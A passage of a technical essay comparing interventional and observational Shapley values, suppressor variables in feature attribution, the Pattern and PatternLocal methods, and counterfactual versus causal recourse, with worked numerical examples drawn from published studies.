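φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the observational scores are

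φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6, or 1 − ρ/2

φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4, or ρ/2

Both calculations are correct, even though the observational version gives 40 per cent of the credit to x₂, a feature that the model does not use. The other version gives x₂ a score of 0 because changing x₂ never changes the output. The observational score is 0.4 because a person who learns only that x₂ is 1 should raise her guess of the prediction from 0 to 0.8. If the features were independent, ρ would be 0 and the two versions would agree.

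One of the two heating models used the temperature at the house, and the other used the temperature at a nearby weather station. Interventional scores give all the credit to whichever thermometer the model uses. Observational scores give about half to each thermometer for both models. These scores fairly describe how much each reading reveals about the prediction, but they don't show which reading would have to change to change the prediction.

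### The experiments of Chen and colleagues

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call interventional scores true to the model and observational scores true to the data. They argue that neither is better in general and recommend choosing between them based on the application.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on the records of 25,535 people from an American health survey to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. It did not use body mass index, so that feature's interventional score was zero. But when they added body mass index to the list of features to score, the observational version gave it a nonzero score and the scores of the other features fell, although the model had not changed. They think this could help expose a model that depends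 on a sensitive feature through its correlates, but concede that an ordinary analysis of correlations can also find such stand-ins.

Another experiment concerned people refused a bank loan. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and recalculated the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking.

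That result was almost certain in advance. In a linear model with weights βᵢ, the interventional score of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average. This is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to its average. The experiment therefore favors scores that predict what the model will do, which is the interventional version's purpose by definition. Because the experiment measures only the model's predictions, it doesn't show whether following such advice would make anyone more likely to repay.

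In the last experiment, which was about discovery, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise, so they knew which genes were the causes. Then they fitted a Lasso, a kind of linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores, once for each kind of score. Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than chance would, and the observational ranking found more than the other at every position in the list.

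A Lasso tends to pick one gene from a group of correlated genes and drop the others. If it drops a gene that matters, that gene's interventional score is zero, whereas the observational version gives it some of the credit. But the observational version also gives credit to correlated genes that have no effect. Suppose x₂ is the true cause in the small example, but the fitted model uses x₁ instead. Switching from the interventional to the observational version raises the score of x₂ from 0 to 0.4, which would get it onto a biologist's list, but it still ranks below x₁.

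This experiment also builds in the goal of explaining the world, because it scores a ranking by how well it identifies causes in the simulated world. The simulation made causes easier to find by including all of them among the measured genes. The pneumonia records did not include treatment, so no method of dividing credit among the recorded features could have credited intensive care.

Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit without observational scores by replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. The elastic net's interventional scores recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso's did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. So interventional scores can also be used for discovery if the model itself spreads its weights over correlated features.

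*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* also says the choice depends on the question, and recommends the observational version for finding which features carry information about the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the choice of v is often the most consequential one in this kind of attribution. It recommends the interventional version for debugging and "mechanism discovery", on the assumption that people can change the features independently. A biologist could read this as the opposite of Chen and colleagues' advice, because "mechanism" might refer to the model or to the cell.

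### The Dummy axiom and the case for intervention

Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from a theorem that they are the only way to divide a total while satisfying a short list of reasonable axioms. One of these, the *Dummy axiom*, requires that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) restates it for models as the requirement that a feature score zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Observational scores violate this axiom, as the 0.4 for x₂ shows.

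The theorem still holds because it is about v. In the observational version, adding x₂ first raises v from 0 to 0.8, so x₂ isn't a dummy player even though it is a dummy feature. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result is no reason to prefer any particular version, because each choice of v has its own unique Shapley values.

They show the effect on the records of 442 diabetes patients, each with ten features. Their Lasso model used only three of the features, but the observational version also gave scores to the other seven. They worry that this could mislead an auditor checking for fairness. A company may have removed a sensitive feature from its model, as the law requires, but an auditor who sees a large score for that feature may conclude that the model still uses it.

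Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version with a causal argument. They distinguish a real feature of a person from the number entered into the program. A person's age may affect her income, but the entry for age does not affect the entry for income, and both feed separately into the output. To find the effect of one entry, one therefore sets it to a value and draws the others from their usual distribution, since setting the first does not change them. This is the interventional v. Janzing and colleagues stress that it describes causation inside the technical system, not among features in the world.

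Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores observationally but used the interventional calculation as an approximation because it was easier. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" the software by following the definition more closely. Current versions of TreeSHAP, the variant for models made of decision trees, use the interventional version by default.

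Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models, in which the interventional scores came closer to the correct ones. But they took βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the correct score, which is the interventional formula, so their case rests on the causal argument. That argument is convincing if the question is what the program does with its inputs. Chen and colleagues reply that the axiom has little value for a biologist, who does not care which of several equally good models the fitting happened to produce.

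### Impossible inputs

The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that don't occur. To find v with only x₂ = 1 available, the program draws x₁ from all cases, and about one draw in 44 is below −2. Among real cases with x₂ = 1, x₁ has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so −2 is more than four standard deviations below the average. Such inputs do no harm when f = x₁, because the formula is the same everywhere, but a neural network or a forest of decision trees may give any output for them.

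Some of the inputs the program constructs are impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. When the program keeps the first two values and draws the third from another row, the third value almost never equals their product. The model has never had to make predictions for such inputs, but the explanation still uses its outputs for them.

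Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much damage this can do. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the cases, all 20 values lay near 0 or all lay near 1. In the rest, the outliers, the first five values lay near 0 and the other 15 near 1, or the reverse. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five features. The interventional version failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The observational version made far fewer errors. The interventional version fails because it can fill the gaps in a row of zeros with values from a row of ones, which creates a new outlier.

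People can also use impossible inputs to manipulate an explanation. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on American census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5 per cent of the data, but its interventional score for sex fell to zero. The two networks' observational scores were similar. Kumar and colleagues report a more deliberate manipulation, in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate illegally on realistic cases but not on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates.

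Frye and colleagues regard the zero for sex as a failure, because both networks have the same bias on real people. But the zero could be correct for the altered network if that network no longer uses the entry for sex and gets the same information from other entries. Frye and colleagues take the non-zero observational score as revealing a bias, while Sundararajan and Najmi call that kind of score misleading. An auditor can't tell from such a score whether the network uses the entry for sex, stand-ins for it, or something legitimate that happens to correlate with it. She can find out by changing entries, as in the test of the invented lender, ideally to combinations that a real person could have.

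Freiesleben and König don't think explanations from impossible inputs should be called true to the model. They grant that such inputs reveal something about the model, which can help with debugging or checking robustness, but they argue that people usually want to know how it behaves where it is supposed to be competent. In their view, every method describes some aspect of a model and neglects others, so the tricks that fool SHAP don't show that it is wrong. They would rather combine several methods, which are harder to fool all at once.

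*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that multiplies the model's output by the probability of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for little. Its version of the Dummy axiom guarantees a feature a score of zero only if neither the model nor the data distribution varies with that feature. Because the scores describe a product of the two, it is harder to say what question they answer. Users may also care more about clarity than realism. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley methods in high-stakes settings, the variant that analysts found clearest draws every missing feature separately, which produces even more impossible inputs.

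### The target is missing from both formulas

The label "true to the data" is too strong for the observational version, whose formula contains the model f and the relations among the features but not the target y. If y were a coin toss and someone fitted the useless model f = x₁ to it, the observational scores would still be 0.6 and 0.4.

Observational scores describe the target only if the model does. Frye and colleagues prove that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, the observational v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given the features in S. They also checked this on survey data about drug use, with a model that used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added on average. These averages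 agreed with the first model's observational scores.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) leaves the model out from the start by defining importance as the amount by which a feature lowers the smallest prediction error that any model could achieve. Suppose that y is x₁ plus noise, the features are correlated as before, and the error is squared error. Then x₂ lowers the error by ρ² = 0.64 on its own and by 0 if x₁ is already available. The Shapley average of the two is 0.32. The 0.64 is relevant to someone who can measure only x₂, and the 0 to someone who already has x₁, so explaining the data can also mean answering more than one question.

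None of these numbers measures a causal effect. A feature unrelated to the target can receive a high score if it is a suppressor variable, which cancels noise in another feature. Some researchers add causal knowledge to the calculation. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric Shapley values, which count only the orders of arrival in which causes come before their effects. In the small example, if x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ always arrives first and the observational scores become 1 and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, they become 0.2 and 0.8. The correlation is 0.8 in either case, so the data can't show which pair is right. *RelShap* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for a feature calculated from another one. In its linear example, half the calculated feature's score moves to the feature it came from.

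The answer to a question about causes in the world depends on which features cause which. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for this prior knowledge a serious limitation, and it is inconvenient, but a method that doesn't need it must be measuring something else.

### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the versions a "catch-22". The interventional version can test the model on impossible inputs. The observational version requires estimating how every possible set of features relates to the others, and d features form 2ᵈ sets. The pneumonia model's 46 features form about 70 trillion, so a program has to approximate, and its errors affect the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi give an extreme case in which no two patients share any exact measurement and the program looks only for exact matches. Any one measurement then identifies a patient, so all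 features get equal scores.

The observational version also depends on which features someone lists. Suppose the small example also includes a feature x₃ that is an exact copy of x₂. The model is still f = x₁, but x₁ now adds 1 in the third of the orders where it comes first and 0.2 in the other two-thirds. Its score falls from 0.6 to 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.47. The two unused features get 0.27 each, so their combined score is higher than that of the only feature the model uses. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same function could reach different figures because they list different features.

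Other problems don't depend on the version. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with an average of 0, and the input is (10, 0.1). The prediction is 1. With either feature alone, the expected prediction is 0, so each feature gets a score of 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other. A score also doesn't show whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose average output is 0 if x is standard normal. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, and her feature gets a score of 2. Any change in x would lower her output, although the positive score might lead her to think that a larger x would raise it.

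Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general solution to feature importance, and advise against using them outside narrow settings where their meaning is clear, such as linear models with independent features. Their objections show that a score is a poor substitute for a specific question, but they don't refute Chen and colleagues' narrower claim that each version can be useful for the right question.

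### Scores without access to the model

All the methods so far need to run the model. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) presents a neural network that estimates Shapley values using only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. It is intended for people whom a company won't allow to access the model, such as a rejected loan applicant or a regulator.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich trained ExplainerPFN on artificial datasets. For each one they drew a random causal graph, generated data from it, fitted a small neural network to the data and computed that network's SHAP values. ExplainerPFN learned to produce the SHAP values from the inputs and predictions alone. They then tried it on 11 real datasets, with a random forest as the model to explain. The correlation between its scores and the forest's actual SHAP values ranged from 0.098, on a dataset about national flags,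 to 0.897, on one about forged banknotes. In a case study on health insurance in Alabama, the correlation was 0.32, and ExplainerPFN greatly overstated the contribution of age.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that different models can make identical predictions and have different Shapley values, so nobody can recover a particular model's scores from a table of its predictions. They infer that because ExplainerPFN has no access to the model, its scores can only be true to the data.

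This inference is doubtful. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and one company uses the model f = x₁ while another uses f = x₂. For the input (1, 1), the interventional scores are 1 and 0 for the first company, and 0 and 1 for the second. Their tables are identical, so ExplainerPFN must return the same scores for both and be wrong about at least one. The observational scores are 0.5 and 0.5 for both companies, and one could calculate them from the table with enough data. The ambiguity that Fonseca and Stoyanovich describe therefore arises only for scores that depend on a model's outputs for inputs outside the data. They also trained and graded ExplainerPFN on the SHAP values of particular models, not on any fact about the processes that generated the data.

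ExplainerPFN doesn't use the true outcomes either. If a lender's model has learned something false about borrowers, ExplainerPFN receives the false predictions and attributes those. Its output is best described as an informed guess about the model, based on how small neural networks usually behave on similar-looking artificial data. Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend it for deciding where to look first, not as a replacement for methods that have access to the model. They also found that a little access improved the results greatly. On a dataset of heart patients, ExplainerPFN's scores had a correlation of 0.397 with the forest's SHAP values, while another network, given ten of the forest's real explanations, reached 0.962.

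Fonseca and Stoyanovich warn that people could misuse approximate scores as evidence of compliance. A company that sent these scores to a rejected customer would tell her what a typical model might have relied on rather than what its own model relied on.

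## Can a faithful account of the model mislead about the world?

An explanation can describe a model's arithmetic exactly and still give people a false idea of the world. In the pneumonia case, people risked mistaking a real pattern in the records for a cause. A good model can also rely on a feature that has no relation to the target.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to people's blood pressure but not to their age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model predicts the disease better if it knows how old the patient is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and that her risk depends only on how far she is above normal. A reading of 140 is 25 too high for a woman of 30 but only 5 too high for a woman of 70. A good model therefore works with

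excess pressure = measured pressure − 100 − age/2

and gives the younger woman the higher risk. If the excess varies in the same way at every age, the disease is equally common among young and old. But age has a negative weight in the formula, and a doctor who reads it may conclude that growing older protects people.

Age is a *suppressor variable* here. It is unrelated to the disease but related to an informative feature, and the model uses it to remove variation in that feature that has nothing to do with the disease. Haufe and colleagues think such cases cast doubt on what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The model's output depends on the age someone enters, but it doesn't vary with age among real patients. If a patient grows ten years older, her normal pressure rises by 5 and the model subtracts 5 more, so her predicted risk stays the same. If a clerk types in an age ten years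 too high, the model subtracts 5 too much and the predicted risk falls.

### How an uninformative feature gets a large weight

The simplest example from Haufe and colleagues has two features, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is independent of the target Y and X₁ = Y − X₂. The blood pressure case has this form if Y is the excess, X₁ is the measured pressure minus 100, and X₂ is minus half the age.

Adding X₂ to both sides gives Y = X₁ + X₂, so the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ is always right. No other weights are as good. With weights w₁ and w₂, the error is

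w₁(Y − X₂) + w₂X₂ − Y = (w₁ − 1)Y + (w₂ − w₁)X₂

If Y and X₂ both average 0, the mean squared error is (w₁ − 1)² Var(Y) + (w₂ − w₁)² Var(X₂), which is zero only if both weights are 1. So X₂ gets the same weight as X₁, although X₂ alone doesn't help predict Y.

In the second example, the target Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The features are X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂, where H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The second feature contains only noise, but it helps a model guess the noise in the first. The best guess of H₁ is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations times H₂, which is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) × H₂ = 1.012 H₂. The model subtracts this guess from X₁:

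X₁ − 1.012 X₂ = Y + (H₁ − 1.012 H₂)

The remaining noise has a variance of 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288, down from 0.8. The model then predicts 1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. It is right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent using X₁ alone and 50 per cent using X₂ alone.

Only the ratio of the weights affects the sign, so Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, scale them until their squares add up to 1. Dividing 1 and −1.012 by √(1 + 1.012²) = 1.423 gives weights of 0.70 and −0.71. The feature that carries no information about the target has a slightly larger weight, in absolute value, than the informative one. With other variances, its weight can be more than twice as large as the informative feature's, so looking only at the top of the ranking doesn't help.

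A feature that is uninformative on its own can still improve predictions. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Her blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate she ate, plus 40 if she has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate, so breakfast alone does not help predict it. But at a glucose reading of 125, by Bayes' rule, the probability of diabetes is 96 per cent if she ate 20 units and 3 per cent if she ate 60, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading. Glucose is a *collider*, a variable with two causes, and knowing its value makes each cause informative about the other.

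### The Statistical Association Property

Haufe's group has proposed a minimum requirement for methods that score features, the *Statistical Association Property* (SAP):

if a method gives Xⱼ a score that indicates importance, then Xⱼ and Y are statistically dependent

The test requires any feature that a method marks as important to be associated with the target, but it doesn't require the method to mark every associated feature. A marked feature doesn't have to be a cause, so asthma in the pneumonia records would pass, and so would the thermometer at the weather station.

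Many popular methods don't have the property. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for what they do in the second example. With the variances above, the formulas give these results:

| Method | What it measures | Result for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the feature | −0.71 |
| LIME | The weights of a linear surrogate fitted around one case | Proportional to −0.71 |
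| Partial dependence plot | The average output at each value of the feature | A line with slope −0.71 |
| Interventional Shapley value | The feature's share of one prediction | −0.71 x₂ |
| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change that reverses the decision | Changes x₂ as well as x₁ |
| Pixel flipping | The rise in squared error without the feature | 0.25 (X₁: 1.02) |
| Permutation importance | The rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 0.51 (X₁: 1.91) |

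Haufe and colleagues add observational Shapley values, integrated gradients (which add up the gradient along a path from a reference input), and two methods that pass scores backwards through a neural network, layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition. A few methods give X₂ exactly zero. One is the M-plot, which shows the average prediction among real cases that share a value of the feature. Here that average is the same for every value of X₂.

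Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested explanation methods on artificial images of 64 pixels. The upper left and lower left contained a signal that depended on the class. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, so a model could use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left. Linear classifiers became almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strong. But LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and several other methods gave substantial scores to the upper right. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation rated it well above the lower left, which contained the signal without the distractor.

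This benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class, so a method that correctly reports how much the classifier relies on the upper right will lose points. Chen and colleagues' experiments similarly favoured whichever kind of Shapley value suited the goal they had built in. The images were also made to contain suppressors, and according to the benchmark paper, it is hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in practice.

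### Deletion tests and readable models

People often test an explanation by deleting the features it ranks highly, and they call it faithful if the model then gets much worse. Suppose Y and X₂ each have a variance of 1 in the simple example. The full model makes no errors. Without X₂ it predicts X₁, which is wrong by X₂, so its mean squared error is 1. Without X₁ it predicts X₂, and its mean squared error is 2. An explanation that marks X₂ as important therefore passes the test.

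Some versions of the test retrain the model after each deletion so that it can adapt to the missing feature. The best linear model using only X₁ predicts X₁/2, with an error of 0.5. That is still worse than 0, so X₂ passes again.

These results are correct, since the model does need X₂, but they are not evidence that X₂ carries information about the target. Wilming and colleagues observe in their theoretical study that one can regard deletion tests as explanation methods in their own right. Shapley values also work by removing features, so their agreement with a deletion test is only weak confirmation of anything beyond the model's behaviour.

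Choosing a readable model doesn't help either, because all the models in these examples are already readable. *DNAMite* (2024), which presents a readable method for predicting survival times, defines a "glass-box" model as one that a collection of simple plots can describe completely. A linear model qualifies because it can be drawn as one straight line for each feature. The plots fully describe how the model makes predictions, but they can't show how a feature is related to the target.

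If X₁ and X₂ were instead independent, each with a variance of 1, and Y were their sum, the best model would again be f(x) = x₁ + x₂, with the same two plots. But X₂ would then account for half of the variation in Y, whereas in the simple example it accounts for none. Nobody who has only f can tell which of these worlds it came from. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even simple models cannot be interpreted unambiguously without knowledge of the data they were trained on. They report the same problem in generalized additive models, which include the readable pneumonia model. Using only a few features does not reliably prevent the problem, since a suppressor may be among those worth keeping.

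### The Pattern method

Haufe and other colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014, when they were working on brain imaging. The *Pattern* method multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the simple example with unit variances, Var(X₁) = 1 + 1 = 2, Cov(X₁, X₂) = −1 and Var(X₂) = 1. The results are

for X₁: 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1

for X₂: (−1) × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0

so the weights (1, 1) become (1, 0). Each result is the covariance between a feature and the model's output. The output here equals Y, and X₂ is independent of Y. In the world where the features are independent, the covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the weights stay at (1, 1). Pattern can distinguish the two worlds because it uses the data as well as the model. In the second example it turns 0.70 and −0.71 into 0.91 and 0.

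The result (1, 0) would be just as misleading if it were read as a description of the model. Someone who saw only those numbers would expect the output to stay the same when x₂ changes, but the output changes by exactly as much as x₂ does.

Pattern also evaluates each feature separately, which can hide real information. Suppose two coins are tossed, with heads counted as 1 and tails as −1, and Y is their product. Neither coin alone is associated with Y, although together they determine it. A method with the SAP must therefore give both coins a score of zero. Martin and Haufe concede that importance measures of this kind are insufficient. (Their version of the example counts the coins as 0 and 1, which doesn't work because each coin is then associated with the product.) They propose a causal version of the Shapley value, which can handle combinations and still gives the breakfast a score of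 zero, but it requires knowing which variables cause which.

### PatternLocal

Neural networks have no single set of weights to convert. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents an extension called PatternLocal, which first fits a linear surrogate to the network around one case, as LIME does. It then takes real data near that case and computes how each feature varies with the surrogate's output. The method uses this output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task and not the model.

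The PatternLocal paper illustrates the method with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent. The target is the sign of s₁ × s₂, so x₃ is a suppressor. The surrogate's weights always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with the surrogate's output is Var(d) × (w₁ − w₂ + w₃), which is therefore zero, so PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero.

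This proof uses covariances from the whole dataset, but the method gives more weight to data near the case. In a very small round neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated, and multiplying by their covariances returns the original weights, including the one for the suppressor. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to contain the correlation but small enough for a linear surrogate to fit. The example also shows that Haufe and colleagues' wording of the SAP is too strict, because PatternLocal rightly gives importance to x₁ and x₂ even though neither is associated with the target on its own.

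Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 artificial images in which the class depended on two block shapes. It clearly beat LIME, integrated gradients and other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of the shapes, and also when the shapes moved and rotated. But when moving shapes appeared against correlated noise, the kind that creates suppressors, two simple edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better.

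The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were also mixed. One measure was how far the importance would have to move to lie on the lesions, so lower scores are better and 0 is perfect. PatternLocal scored 0.166 and integrated gradients scored 0.101. When Gjølbye and colleagues counted only regions with an importance above 0.9, PatternLocal scored best at 0.102, and the next best method scored 0.158. Even with this cutoff, 83 per cent of PatternLocal's importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54 per cent for integrated gradients, whose results varied widely from scan to scan. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" is therefore too strong.

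PatternLocal needs representative training data close to the case it explains. It also needs inputs aligned so that a given pixel means much the same thing in every image. Such alignment is realistic for brain scans but not for holiday photographs. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the true answers on a separate set of images, which nobody has for a real diagnosis.

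### Which purposes need the property?

Haufe and colleagues claim that the usual purposes of explanation, including checking models, making discoveries and finding out where to intervene, all require the SAP. The natural reply is that an auditor rightly wants to know that the model responds to X₂. The weight of −0.71 correctly shows this, and the mistake is to read it as a fact about the target. Janzing and colleagues' argument for interventional Shapley values supports this reply, since they too wanted to describe what a program does with its inputs.

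The reply is right about maintaining a model. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants to know which features a model uses so that she can drop the rest. If she relied on Pattern in the second example, she would drop X₂, and accuracy would fall from 97 to 87 per cent. Wilming and colleagues also grant in their benchmark study that knowing a feature's influence on the output can help with debugging.

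The auditor is also right when the question is how a model will behave somewhere new. Suppose a hospital adopts the blood pressure model in a country where normal pressure rises by only a quarter of a point per year of age. The model will subtract too much from old people's readings and underestimate their risk. If the hospital had seen that age was given an importance of zero, it would have no reason to check for this.

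Haufe's group is right about the doctor and mostly right about the scientist. A doctor who sees that age counted may come to believe that it affects the disease, or may reject a good model because she knows that it doesn't. If she reads the score as a statement about the model only, it can't help her judge whether the model's reasons make medical sense, because that depends on what age is doing in the formula. She can't work this out from the score, because the same model could have come from either of the two worlds.

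A scientist looking for features that are individually related to a disease needs a method that satisfies the SAP, because a suppressor on her list is a false lead. Other researchers hope that explanations will reveal new associations of any kind. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this hope with a disease that depends on an unknown combination of genes. As with the two coins, each gene may be unrelated to the disease on its own, and a method that strictly satisfied the SAP would then miss them.

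People looking for faults in a model need to know both what it responds to and why. Suppose an image classifier responds to a watermark. It may have learned to recognise a class by the watermark, which is a serious fault because the watermark may be missing or mean something else in new images. Or it may use the watermark only to cancel out unwanted variation, in which case it won't necessarily do worse on images without the watermark. According to *Feature salience* (2026), another study from Haufe's group, feature attribution alone can't distinguish these two cases. A developer can start by checking whether the watermark is more common in one class than in another.

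Checking for discrimination also requires knowledge of both the model and the world. Haufe and colleagues imagine a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. Suppose that men and women do a job equally well, but women score lower on a test for reasons unrelated to the job. A model that predicts job performance from test score and sex will add points for women. If an auditor sees the weight on sex and has the feature removed, the model will rank women lower than men on average. But the weight also means that a man and a woman with the same test score get different predictions, which may break a rule against treating applicants differently because of their sex, whatever the reason. The auditor needs the weight to find the unequal treatment, and data on test scores and job performance to predict the effect of removing it.

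## Does advice that changes the model's decision also change the outcome?

When a model's decision goes against someone, that person may care less about the reasons than about what to do next. Counterfactual explanations seem to offer both. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and would have got a loan if she had earned £45,000. As with the invented lender, the explanation is the record x nearest to her actual record x₀ that reverses the model's yes-or-no decision h:

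minimise dist(x, x₀) subject to h(x) ≠ h(x₀)

The formula does not include the target, whether she will repay. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare a model's output to a belief, such as the belief that a man is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. The believer would not trust him if he had another star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. One can therefore find counterfactuals without knowing what causes what. But Wachter and colleagues also want counterfactuals to show people what to change to get a better decision in future, and people have to make those changes in the world.

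### Cough drops at the hospital door

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that admits visitors without a recent Covid test only if a model predicts that they are free of the disease. In their simulation, half of the visitors have had the vaccine. Of these, 91 per cent are free of Covid, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. The disease causes symptoms, but 5 per cent of infected visitors have none, and 5 per cent of healthy visitors have some anyway. A logistic regression fitted to 2,000 simulated visitors gives roughly

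log-odds of being free of Covid = −4.3 + 3.7 (if vaccinated) + 5.1 (if free of symptoms)

An unvaccinated man with a cough scores −4.3, a probability of about 1 per cent, and the hospital turns him away. Without the cough he would score 0.8, or 69 per cent, and be admitted. A vaccinated man with a cough scores −0.6, or 35 per cent, and is also turned away. The model admits everyone without symptoms and nobody else, so the easiest way to be admitted is to suppress the cough with cough drops.

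Taking cough drops changes the model's prediction but not whether the person is infected. Of the people the model turns away, 95 per cent have Covid and 5 per cent have symptoms but no Covid. If they all take cough drops, the model admits them all, and its accuracy for this group falls from 95 to 5 per cent. König and colleagues call a favourable decision *acceptance* and a favourable state of the real target *improvement*. *Gaming* is acceptance without improvement.

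Advice to a rejected person can have three different aims, and they require different knowledge.

| Aim | Condition the advice must meet | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Change the decision | The model accepts the altered record | The model |
| Change it through actions a person can take | The model accepts the record the person will have after acting, side effects included | The model, and how the features affect one another |
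| Improve the outcome | The real target probably becomes favourable | What causes the target |

### Actions and their side effects

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue that people can learn from a counterfactual where they need to get to, but not how to get there. In their example, someone earns $75,000 a year, has $25,000 in the bank, and gets a loan if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The total is $200,000, so the counterfactual is a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this position save 30 per cent of their salary, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total, and a raise of $10,000 is enough. By the paper's measure, getting that raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance.

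Advice can also fail when changing one feature changes others. A farming team that follows advice to move its rice to higher ground may find that the predicted yield stays the same, because the air cools by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't affect any others.

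They therefore search for the action that takes the least effort in a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each feature as a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors. They infer the person's background factors from her record, set the chosen feature to its new value, and recompute every feature that depends on it. For a 32-year-old man who had asked a German bank for a loan of $1,938, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older. The causal advice was to apply a year later for $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period. Across 50 rejected applicants, counterfactual advice required on average 39 per cent more effort than causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. These differences depend on a causal graph that the researchers assumed and on equations that they estimated by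 linear regression.

One can't learn the causal graph from observational data alone, because opposite causal directions can produce the same correlations. Even experiments may not be enough to learn the equations. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that when the changed features affect others, one generally can't guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, whatever data one has.

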